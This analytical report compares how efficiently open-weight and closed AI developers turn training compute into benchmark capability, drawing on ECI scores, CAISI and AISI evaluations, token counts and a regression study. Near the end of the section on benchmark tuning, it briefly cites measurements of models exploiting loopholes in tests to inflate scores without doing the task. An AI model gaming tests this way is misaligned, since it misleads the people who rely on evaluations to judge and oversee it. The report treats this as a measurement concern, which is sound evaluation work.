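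| Later model | Earlier model | Months | ECI difference | Compute ratio | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | +4.1 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 7 | +4.2 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | o1 | 5 | −0.6 | 10 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 6 | −1.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

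With a g of 6, the remaining factor is about 4 to 5.5 for each pair. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the compute figures for GPT-4o and o1 rest on the same guess, GPT-5's figure is another guess, and the only row with calculated totals for both models includes no closed model.

The comparison of V3 and GPT-4o is the most sensitive to g because the seven months between them is the longest interval. V3 has a sixfold advantage at a g of 3 and almost none at 60. Accounting for V3's higher ECI would increase its advantage at any value of g. A twofold error in the estimate of GPT-4o's compute, which is about average for the method, would change the result as much as moving g from 6 to 20.

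Dividing these remainders again by the saving from a mixture-of-experts design or a better optimizer would count that saving twice, because g already includes the spread of such techniques.

The same formula can be applied to the average lag between open and closed models. Epoch AI measured this lag for each day from January to May 2026 by taking the best open-weight model and finding the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the benchmark data. This gives the four-month average, and requiring a strictly higher score raises it to six months. The true lag may be longer, because closed developers don't always release their most capable models and open models tend to do worse on private tests. Epoch AI had found an average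 lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

A lag of four months explains a factor of 1.4 in compute if g is 3, 1.8 if it is 6, 2.5 if it is 16 and 3.9 if it is 60. To explain a tenfold difference, g would have to be 1,000, or 100 with a lag of six months. The lag alone therefore can't explain a tenfold difference at any of the usual estimates of progress. Either open developers were more efficient than the closed developers in these pairs, or the estimates of closed models' compute are too high.

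### Was DeepSeek-V3 on trend?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted that DeepSeek had come close to US frontier models in some respects at lower cost. He thought the cost was lower mostly because DeepSeek's models came later, and argued that the result did not weaken the case for restricting chip exports to China.

Amodei's calculation, quoted by DatacenterDynamics, starts from a historical fall in cost of about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model three to four times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o was due around the time DeepSeek-V3 was released. V3 was also worse than those models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve. Amodei multiplied the two factors and concluded that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost about eight times less than the US models.

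At a rate of fourfold a year, a three- to fourfold saving takes 9.5 to 12 months, but V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o and six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei, however, was counting from training, not release. In a passage quoted by BGR, he dated Sonnet's training to 9 to 12 months before his essay and V3's to November or December 2024. The interval is therefore about 7 to 11 months, which gives an expected saving of 2.2 to 3.6 times.

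The extra factor of two for lower quality is harder to support. On the ECI, V3 scores 4 points above GPT-4o, 3 points above the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about a point below the October version. Amodei said Sonnet remained well ahead in many internal and external evaluations, and Anthropic may have seen weaknesses in V3 that the index misses. But without the factor of two, the trend predicts a saving of less than fourfold.

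The saving depends on whether it is measured in dollars or FLOP. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20–40 million, Sonnet cost roughly four to seven times as much as V3, which cost $5.6 million. Sonnet used an estimated 8 times as many FLOP. Allowing for V3's lower quality, Amodei's trend predicts a ratio of 4.5 to 7, which is close to the cost ratio and slightly below the FLOP ratio. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, DeepSeek used about 2 to 4 times fewer FLOP than the trend predicts.

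Amodei's supporting example is weaker. He noted that the price of using a model fell tenfold in the 15 months between the original GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also the better model. That is about sixfold a year. But such prices depend on model size, hardware and profit margin, and estimated training compute rose from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 to 2.7 × 10^25 for Sonnet.

Amodei also said V3 performed close to the level of US models seven to ten months older. The ECI suggests a shorter lag, since V3 scores slightly above the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google released three months earlier. Amodei knew Anthropic's costs far better than any outsider, but he was assessing a competitor while arguing for a policy that would restrict it.

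Amodei's argument succeeds against the most dramatic claims, such as the eighteenfold cost ratio between V3's final training run and a loosely defined $100 million for GPT-4o. It is less convincing as evidence that DeepSeek had no advantage. A model can be on trend and still ahead of its competitors, because some company has to reach each point on the trend first. Amodei wrote that the first company to demonstrate the expected reductions was Chinese. Whether US companies could have matched V3 in December 2024 depends on small closed models whose compute outsiders have not been able to estimate.

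### Closed developers' own gains

OpenAI's saving in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was larger than DeepSeek's trend-adjusted saving. GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4.5, released five months earlier, and Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 also used less training compute. The exact numbers are uncertain, but by the figures in the table, GPT-5 used 5.8 times less compute and scored 12 points higher. At a g of 6, the trend over five months would account for a factor of only 2.1.

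Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction in compute mainly to reasoning. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, developers could match a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

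OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or trained a smaller model with as much compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and that competition pushed the company to release something sooner. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as "a big disaster".

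OpenAI had these methods before DeepSeek did, since o1-preview came out four months before R1, so reasoning saved compute for both closed and open models. Closed developers did not all use it equally well, if the guesses about their compute are right. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scored 2.6 points lower with about 7.6 times as much compute. That factor of 7.6 is larger than any of the open-closed factors that remain after adjusting for release dates at a g of 6.

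A compute saving this large is unlikely to recur every year. Post-training compute was growing so fast in 2025 that Epoch AI expected it to become a large part of total training compute within about a year. After that, Epoch AI expected further growth to require larger training runs, and it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5's capability per training FLOP was high partly because OpenAI had spent more on finding out how to train it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and projected that it would spend about $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments. GPT-5's smaller final run therefore does not mean that OpenAI used less compute overall.

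## Whether equal benchmark scores mean equal capability

The compute factors so far rely on benchmark scores to judge whether two models are equally capable. If the scores overstate an open-weight model's capability, its true equal is a weaker closed model, which probably took less compute to train, so the factor shrinks. This can happen when the open-weight model was trained on material close to the tests, writes much longer answers than the closed model, or is strong mainly in the subjects that benchmarks cover best. There is good evidence of longer answers and uneven strengths, but the evidence of training towards the tests is more doubtful.

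### Public and private tests

Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so some may end up in the training data by accident, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score rises. Both are much harder with a private benchmark, so a model whose public score was raised in either way should do worse there.

*How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis by the team that runs the private benchmark WeirdML, compared how far open models lag closed ones on 9 public and 8 private benchmarks. The team set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Across about 110 measurements, the latest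 gaps were 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

The team suspects that open developers train towards the tests, fail to filter benchmark questions out of their data, or both. But some of the difference may come from the testing. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, to keep the questions away from the developers, and a faulty installation can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. The private benchmarks also contain different kinds of task from the public ones. All three benchmarks in the team's "reasoning" category are private, so we can't tell from the data whether open models do worse there because the questions are secret or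 because the models are weaker at reasoning.

The method may also overstate the lag. When an open model passes several thresholds at once, the lower ones contribute longer gaps. A commenter on the post worked out what would happen if DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored around 40 per cent on the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The higher thresholds would add a gap of five months and the lower ones gaps of eight or nine months, though only the five-month gap would describe the model's actual level.

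### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks and found it about level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4-Pro had looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI combines results much as the ECI does, on a scale where each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the odds of solving a task were about 3 times as high for Opus 4.6 as for V4-Pro, and about 14 times as high for GPT-5.5.

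CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4-Pro did badly. But it gave five subject areas equal weight and tested V4-Pro's abstract reasoning only with ARC-AGI-2, so the model's 46 per cent there, against 63 for Opus 4.6, had a large effect on the total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek conceded a lag of about 3 to 6 months behind the leaders in its technical paper.

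In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
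| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | Public | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | Public | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |

Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on PortBench, which is what tuning to public tests would produce. However, Opus 4.8 shows a similar pattern, beating GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test but trailing it by 17 on PortBench. Either Anthropic also tuned its model to the public test or the two benchmarks measure different skills. GLM-5.2 also does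 badly on both hacking benchmarks, although they are public and Z.ai could have trained on them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter lag in hacking than the private benchmarks suggest. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports tests in which each model had five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. The lag was longer in simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older and V4-Pro fell short of one seven months older. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar result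 from Epoch AI's hacking index, on which a later model, GLM-5.3, matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

### Longer answers

A model can make up for less training by using more compute to answer each question, which the training FLOP count doesn't include. Each token it writes takes about two operations per active parameter, and it can use those tokens to try an approach, check the result and start again. Suppose a model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time in one attempt and can reliably recognise a correct answer. In four independent attempts it succeeds 76 per cent of the time, because the chance that all four fail is 0.7^4, or 24 per cent. Reaching 76 per cent in a single attempt might have required a much larger training run.

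*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many tokens models use on 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, V4-Flash, solved 82.5 per cent of them at maximum effort, using an average of 83,585 tokens per problem. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 82.0 per cent, using an average of 3,177. V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens overall, 14 times as many in coding and 34 times as many in mathematics.

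V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, so the arithmetic for one problem comes to:

2 × 13 billion × 83,585 ≈ 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP

This leaves out attention, which V4's compressed design keeps fairly small. OpenAI does not publish GPT-5.4's active parameter count. If it were 100 billion, GPT-5.4 would need 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP per problem, and V4-Flash would use about 3.4 times as many, not 26 times. The two models would use the same amount if GPT-5.4 had 342 billion active parameters.

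Prices can't replace this calculation. Answers to all 200 problems cost less from DeepSeek's V4-Flash ($4.70) than from GPT-5.4 ($9.50) because V4-Flash was about 53 times cheaper per token. Some of that difference in price per token reflects profit margins and chip costs.

Longer answers can cancel a saving in training compute if people use the model enough. Pre-training V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as writing 1.1 billion answers of this length. If a developer saved 10^25 FLOP in training but each answer took an extra 10^15, the saving would be gone after ten billion answers, a plausible number for a popular service.

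The 26-fold gap is larger than a typical one because Du and colleagues selected the problems on which token counts varied most between models. They also ran every model at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most likely next token. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings, and a model that tends to repeat itself at temperature zero would write less with those settings. On the broader Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote 130 million tokens against a median of 100 million, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026), though it is unclear how many closed models that median includes.

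Closed models can also use many tokens. In OckBench, Claude Opus 4.6 used 28,582 tokens per problem, while its successor, Opus 4.7, used 7,481 at nearly the same accuracy. V4-Flash used only 2.9 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6. In AISI's network attack tests, which limited every model to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model.

A single training run can produce different scores, depending on how long the model is allowed to think. GPT-5.5 solved 86 per cent of the OckBench problems at medium effort and 90 per cent at its highest setting, which used 2.8 times as many tokens. A fair comparison of training efficiency would give an open and a closed model the same inference compute per problem, but outsiders can't do this without knowing the closed model's active parameter count. Limiting tokens, as CAISI and AISI do, is a reasonable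 compromise, although it lets a model with more active parameters use more compute.

### Uneven strengths

Open models tend to come closest to closed ones in mathematics and factual knowledge, and to fall behind on tasks that require many steps. In late 2025 CAISI compared GPT-5 with Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons before answering. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1 per cent on competition mathematics problems, against 91.8 for GPT-5, and was half a point behind on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40.0 per cent, against 73.5 for GPT-5.

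The same pattern appears in a model used for the compute factors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in the same month as the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. In CAISI's results, R1 leads by 2.5 points on GPQA science questions and 5.4 points on the competition mathematics set, but it scores 44.6 per cent on software engineering, compared with 66.7 per cent for Opus 4. A benchmark average with many question-and-answer tests would put the two models close together, while one made up mostly of long tasks would put R1 well behind.

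Kimi K3 only partly fits this pattern. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. News Anyway reports that K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for building web pages and second on an Artificial Analysis test of agents doing office work. The office-work result suggests that K3's strengths extend beyond short coding and mathematics problems.

Kimi K3's hacking results are weaker. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached an average of step 17 in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best US models reached step 28.5. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind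 of break-in, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. The agencies ran only a few tests and call these results preliminary.

A developer may also deliberately lower a model's hacking scores. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot reduced the ability of K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, to write working exploits before releasing its weights. A poor score on such tasks would therefore be weak evidence of the model's general capability.

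Independent measurements of open models' performance on long tasks are scarce. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task at which a model fails half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?* gives METR's figure for Kimi K2 in November 2025 as 58 minutes, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then nine months old. The September version of K2 also has nearly the same ECI as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if METR tested that version, its result supports the ECI. The date suggests that METR instead tested K2 Thinking, which came out in November and probably has a higher ECI. If so, the ECI may overrate the model's ability on long tasks.

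The choice of tests can change an overall ranking within weeks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, adding a test of how often models make up facts. After that change, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives K3.1 Pro 47 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, 65, with OpenAI, Google and Meta also ahead of Moonshot. New closed models account for part of the shift, so the two reports don't show how much the new tests alone lowered K3.1 Pro's ranking.

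### How far the compute factor falls

Each of these problems can be expressed by lowering the open model's score by a few ECI points. In the Llama 3.1 scores, one point corresponds to about 1.21 times as much compute between the two smaller models and about 1.57 times between the two larger ones. The table applies both rates to R1 and o1, which had a compute factor of 4.7 after a correction for release dates at sixfold progress a year.

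| R1's true position | Factor at 1.21 per point | Factor at 1.57 per point |
|---|---|---|
| Same as its ECI | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 points lower | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 4 points lower | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 points lower | 1.5 | 0.3 |

A factor below 1 would mean that DeepSeek needed more compute than OpenAI. The higher rate probably exaggerates the effect, because Llama 3.1 405B used an unusual amount of compute for its score. Even at the lower rate, a four-point error would halve DeepSeek's advantage, and an error that size is within the uncertainty of a single ECI score.

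The gap between public and private benchmarks suggests how large the error might be. Open models lag about four months further behind on private benchmarks. The best closed ECI score rose 7.2 points in the eight months between o1 and GPT-5, so four months correspond to about 3.6 points. Subtracting all 3.6 points would reduce the factor of 4.7 to between 0.9 and 2.4, but it would count part of the problem twice, because the ECI already includes private benchmarks such as FrontierMath and WeirdML. Subtracting half gives a factor of 2.1 to 3.3.

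CAISI's finding that V4-Pro is level with GPT-5 allows a check that doesn't use ECI points. GPT-5 took an estimated 6.8 times as much training compute as V4-Pro, which came out eight months later. Efficiency gains of sixfold a year would account for a factor of 3.3 over that time, leaving DeepSeek with an advantage of about 2.1 times. At sixteenfold a year, almost no advantage would be left. This estimate depends on a guess about GPT-5's training compute and leaves out V4-Pro's post-training, but like the other calculation, it puts the advantage nearer to two than to five.

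### What would count against tuning

Tests written after a model's release give the clearest evidence of whether its developer tuned it to benchmarks. Open-weight models suit such tests because a downloaded copy can't change. If open and closed models with equal public scores also did equally well on new tests of the same skills, it would be hard to maintain the suspicion that open models are tuned more to benchmarks. That suspicion would also weaken if closed models' scores fell as much as open models' scores on new questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI (now CAISSI), says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and he does not limit this to open models.

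Some results already suggest that open models' benchmark scores reflect real capability. On AISI's short hacking tasks, open models lagged closed ones by four to five months, no longer than on public benchmarks. The testing company Vals ran its own simulated attacks on company networks, in which an open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks and OpenAI's best restricted hacking model completed 81 per cent. The Vals figures come second-hand from *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an article on the Russian technology site the-geek.ru. They cover a single subject, but a model tuned only to well-known benchmarks would be unlikely to come so close.

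A new test still has to give each model a fair chance. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt that Z.ai supplies for formatting answers. Without the prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. A tester who wrote new problems but didn't know about the prompt could easily have mistaken that drop for evidence of tuning.

Models can also raise their scores by exploiting loopholes in a test without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes measurements by the safety company Gray Swan, in which open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had among the highest rates of this behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, but two other closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates of 51 and 63 per cent. Keeping the questions private would not prevent this inflation, because a model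 can find a loophole in a test it has never seen.

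## What regressions across hundreds of models show about developer efficiency

A comparison of two models can be skewed if one is unusually good or bad for its compute, as Llama 3.1 405B was. A regression over hundreds of models averages out such outliers. Regressions show that some developers get far more capability per FLOP than others, but they don't show that open-weight developers as a group do better or worse than closed ones. The most direct study overstates DeepSeek's compute, which makes the company look less efficient than it was.

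That study is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, for which Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson collected training compute and MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and corrected the scores for random guessing.

### How the regression works

The regression splits each model's score, y, into five parts:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

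The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Log-odds suit a test score because they have no ceiling, while a percentage has to level off near 100. The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e^0.789, or about 2.2. That raises a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent, or 80 per cent to 90 per cent.

The period effect captures progress that the whole field shares, so it is the same for all models released at about the same time. The developer effect is common to all of one developer's models. Mertens and colleagues estimated it for ten major developers relative to a group of small ones. The remainder is specific to each model.

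An effect in log-odds becomes a compute factor, M, if one asks how much extra compute would have raised the score equally:

β × log₁₀(M) = effect, so M = 10^(effect/β)

OpenAI's effect is 0.805. Dividing it by 0.789 gives 1.02, and 10^1.02 is 10.5, so small developers would need 10.5 times OpenAI's compute to get the same score. Because the effect is in the exponent, a modest error in it causes a large error in the multiplier M.

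### What the study found

Training compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in log-odds across all 809 models and 45 per cent among the major developers' models. Developer effects explain 14 to 34 per cent, depending on the sample, and shared progress explains 3 to 10 per cent. The remaining third to half is specific to individual models.

Shared progress was a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ends in September 2023, and the last, which begins in July 2024. All of it happened before the last period, since the estimate for the middle period was already 7.8. The factor depends heavily on the sample. The same conversion, applied to the study's other regressions, gives about 2 for the major developers' models and about 50 for the larger half of those models.

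Models from the same developer also differ widely. After allowing for compute and date, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, which is roughly the difference between scoring 78 and 50 per cent. Some of the spread comes from fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) rather than the quality of the main training. Mertens and colleagues gave many fine-tuned versions in their data the token count of the base model, and 770 of the models on their main source, Hugging Face's leaderboard, are built on 211 base models.

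The study attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to scale. The figures are 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. These shares depend on the starting point from which compute is counted. The published numbers fit a starting point of about 10^18 FLOP, and a starting point of 10^22 FLOP would lower them to about 52 and 81 per cent.

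The change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on a starting point. Log-odds rose by 2.5, while compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. On the regression's slope, that compute growth alone would have raised log-odds by 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta added 0.3. But GPT-4.5 did poorly for an OpenAI model of its size, and Llama 2 70B had done well for a Meta model, which together lowered the total by 1.3.

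Efficiency matters more for small models. Google's Flan-UL2 passed 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with 10^21.4, about a fiftieth as much. Mertens and colleagues attribute the reduction about equally to shared progress and developer effects. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger trained model and training what was left to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 FLOP, enough for about 100 billion tokens, excludes the larger model's training, so part of the reduction comes from leaving that compute out.

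### Can the developer effects rank open and closed developers?

The table converts the published effects into compute factors relative to small developers. The intervals are calculated here from the published standard errors, with β held at 0.789.

| Developer | Models in this period | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |
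| Meta | Open | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 | 1–23 |
| Google | Both | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 | 2–19 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Mostly open | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 | 2–22 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 | 0.2–380 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10.5 | 0.2–550 |
| xAI | Mostly closed | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| 01-AI | Mostly open | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 9–57 |
| Microsoft | Open | 1.407 | 0.086 | about 60 | 37–99 |
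| Nvidia | Open | 1.412 | 0.070 | about 60 | 41–92 |

The intervals for the closed developers are far too wide to rank them. OpenAI could be anywhere from five times less efficient than small developers to 550 times more efficient. Without those intervals, the estimated factors would rank open-weight developers as both the most and the least efficient, with closed developers in between.

Most of that width probably comes from uncertainty about the slope. OpenAI's models are much larger than those of small developers, so the comparison depends on predicting how a small developer would have done with thousands of times more compute. Small changes in the slope could make OpenAI look anywhere from ordinary to extraordinary, with a steeper slope making it look less efficient. The intervals for Microsoft and Nvidia are probably too narrow because the standard errors are clustered by developer.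 When a developer also has its own term in the regression, such errors largely miss the scatter among its models.

OpenAI's estimated advantage over DeepSeek is a factor of 4.6. The 95 per cent interval for that ratio is 0.07 to about 300 if the errors in the two effects are independent, and about 0.3 to 70 if they move together, as they would if both came from the slope. Both intervals include values below 1, so DeepSeek could be the more efficient of the two.

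The order of developers also changes with the sample. The next table shows each developer's factor divided by DeepSeek's in three of the study's regressions, so a value below 1 means the developer is less efficient than DeepSeek.

| Developer | All 809 models | Major developers' 122 models | Larger half of those 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
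| Google | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Microsoft | 27 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | 4.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| xAI | 5.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |

Microsoft's huge advantage almost disappears among large models, so it must come from small ones such as the Phi series, which Microsoft trained partly on synthetic text. DeepSeek ranks last in the full sample but well ahead of Meta and Alibaba among large models. The study finds that developers of smaller models tend to be more efficient, though this relationship is not statistically significant.

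### How the data count DeepSeek's compute

Mertens and colleagues calculate compute with the 6ND rule, but at least for DeepSeek-V3 they appear to have used the total parameter count instead of the active one. They estimate V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the 6.0 × 10^25 that the total count gives, while the active count gives 10^24.5.

This mistake is easy to make with one of the study's sources. LifeArchitect's *Models Table*, a public list of more than 700 language models, gives the total parameter count for mixture-of-experts models, according to its data dictionary. It lists V3 at 685 billion parameters.

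The mistake makes V3 look 18 times less efficient than it was. It also lowers DeepSeek's overall factor, by an amount that depends on how many of the company's models in the data use the design, because the developer effect is roughly an average over those models. If half did, and each had its compute overstated tenfold, correcting the figures would raise DeepSeek's factor from 2.3 to about 7, level with Alibaba's. The mistake does not lower Meta's factor, because Meta's models in this period were all dense.

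Among large models, the correction could put DeepSeek ahead of OpenAI. If the compute estimates for all of DeepSeek's large models were ten times too high, OpenAI's 4.2-fold lead would become a DeepSeek lead of about 2.4-fold. But OpenAI's estimates may need a similar correction, since some of its models may also be mixtures of experts.

### How the data count closed models' compute

The study's compute figures for leading closed models come from guesses in the *Models Table*. The table lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters, and the study puts its training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP, about ten times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^26. The study's compute figure and the table's parameter count imply about 120 trillion training tokens, nearly four times as many as DeepSeek used for V4.

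Entries for later models suggest that the guesses are unreliable. The list puts GPT-5 at 300 billion parameters and GPT-5.1 at 2 trillion, and it puts Claude Opus 4 at 6 trillion and Opus 4.1 at 2 trillion. Changes that large between minor versions seem unlikely.

If the compute figures for OpenAI's models were three times too high on average, the company's true factor would be about 31 instead of 10.5. If they were three times too low, it would be 3.5. The intervals in the table don't include this uncertainty because they treat every compute figure as exact.

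The guess for GPT-4.5 also affects the finding about scale. With Epoch AI's estimate, growth in compute would account for 2.1 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds since Llama 2 70B. Scale would still be the largest factor but would no longer explain the whole rise.

To remove doubtful compute figures for closed models, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from LifeArchitect. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model of the last period, with a corrected score of 73.2 per cent, against 30.2 for Llama 2 70B. They attribute 1.5 of this rise of 1.8 in log-odds to scale, but they use an inflated compute figure for V3. If its compute were calculated from active parameters, scale would contribute only 0.5, or about a quarter of the rise. The four contributions in the published breakdown add up to only 1.2, but the table gives a total of 2.5.

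### The study's other checks

The study's remaining checks mostly concern the form of the regression:

- Bending the log-odds curve so that scores level off differently at the top and bottom made little difference.
- Replacing the three periods with quarters, or with a smooth trend over months, left the developer effects similar.
- Counting IBM, Mistral or Tencent as major developers gave similar results.
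- Letting β differ between periods produced slightly steeper slopes later on, but the changes were not statistically significant.
- Repeating the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, raised shared progress from 7.5-fold to 11-fold and the spread within developers from 41-fold to 186-fold.

None of these checks replaces total parameters with active ones. The sample also had too few models to let developer effects change over time, so a single DeepSeek effect covers both V3 and much earlier models. A company that improved quickly would get a factor that fits neither its early models nor its latest ones.

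The slope also seems to vary with model size. Among major developers' models, β is 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. With the flatter slope and Epoch AI's compute estimate, scale would explain only about half of the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

### Observational scaling laws

The regression builds on a method from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Researchers normally fit a scaling law by training a series of models at different sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used 77 published base models from 21 families, such as Llama 2 with its three sizes. They reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few weighted averages chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. One such average captured nearly 80 per cent of it, and three captured about 97. Within a family, f, capability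 rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f

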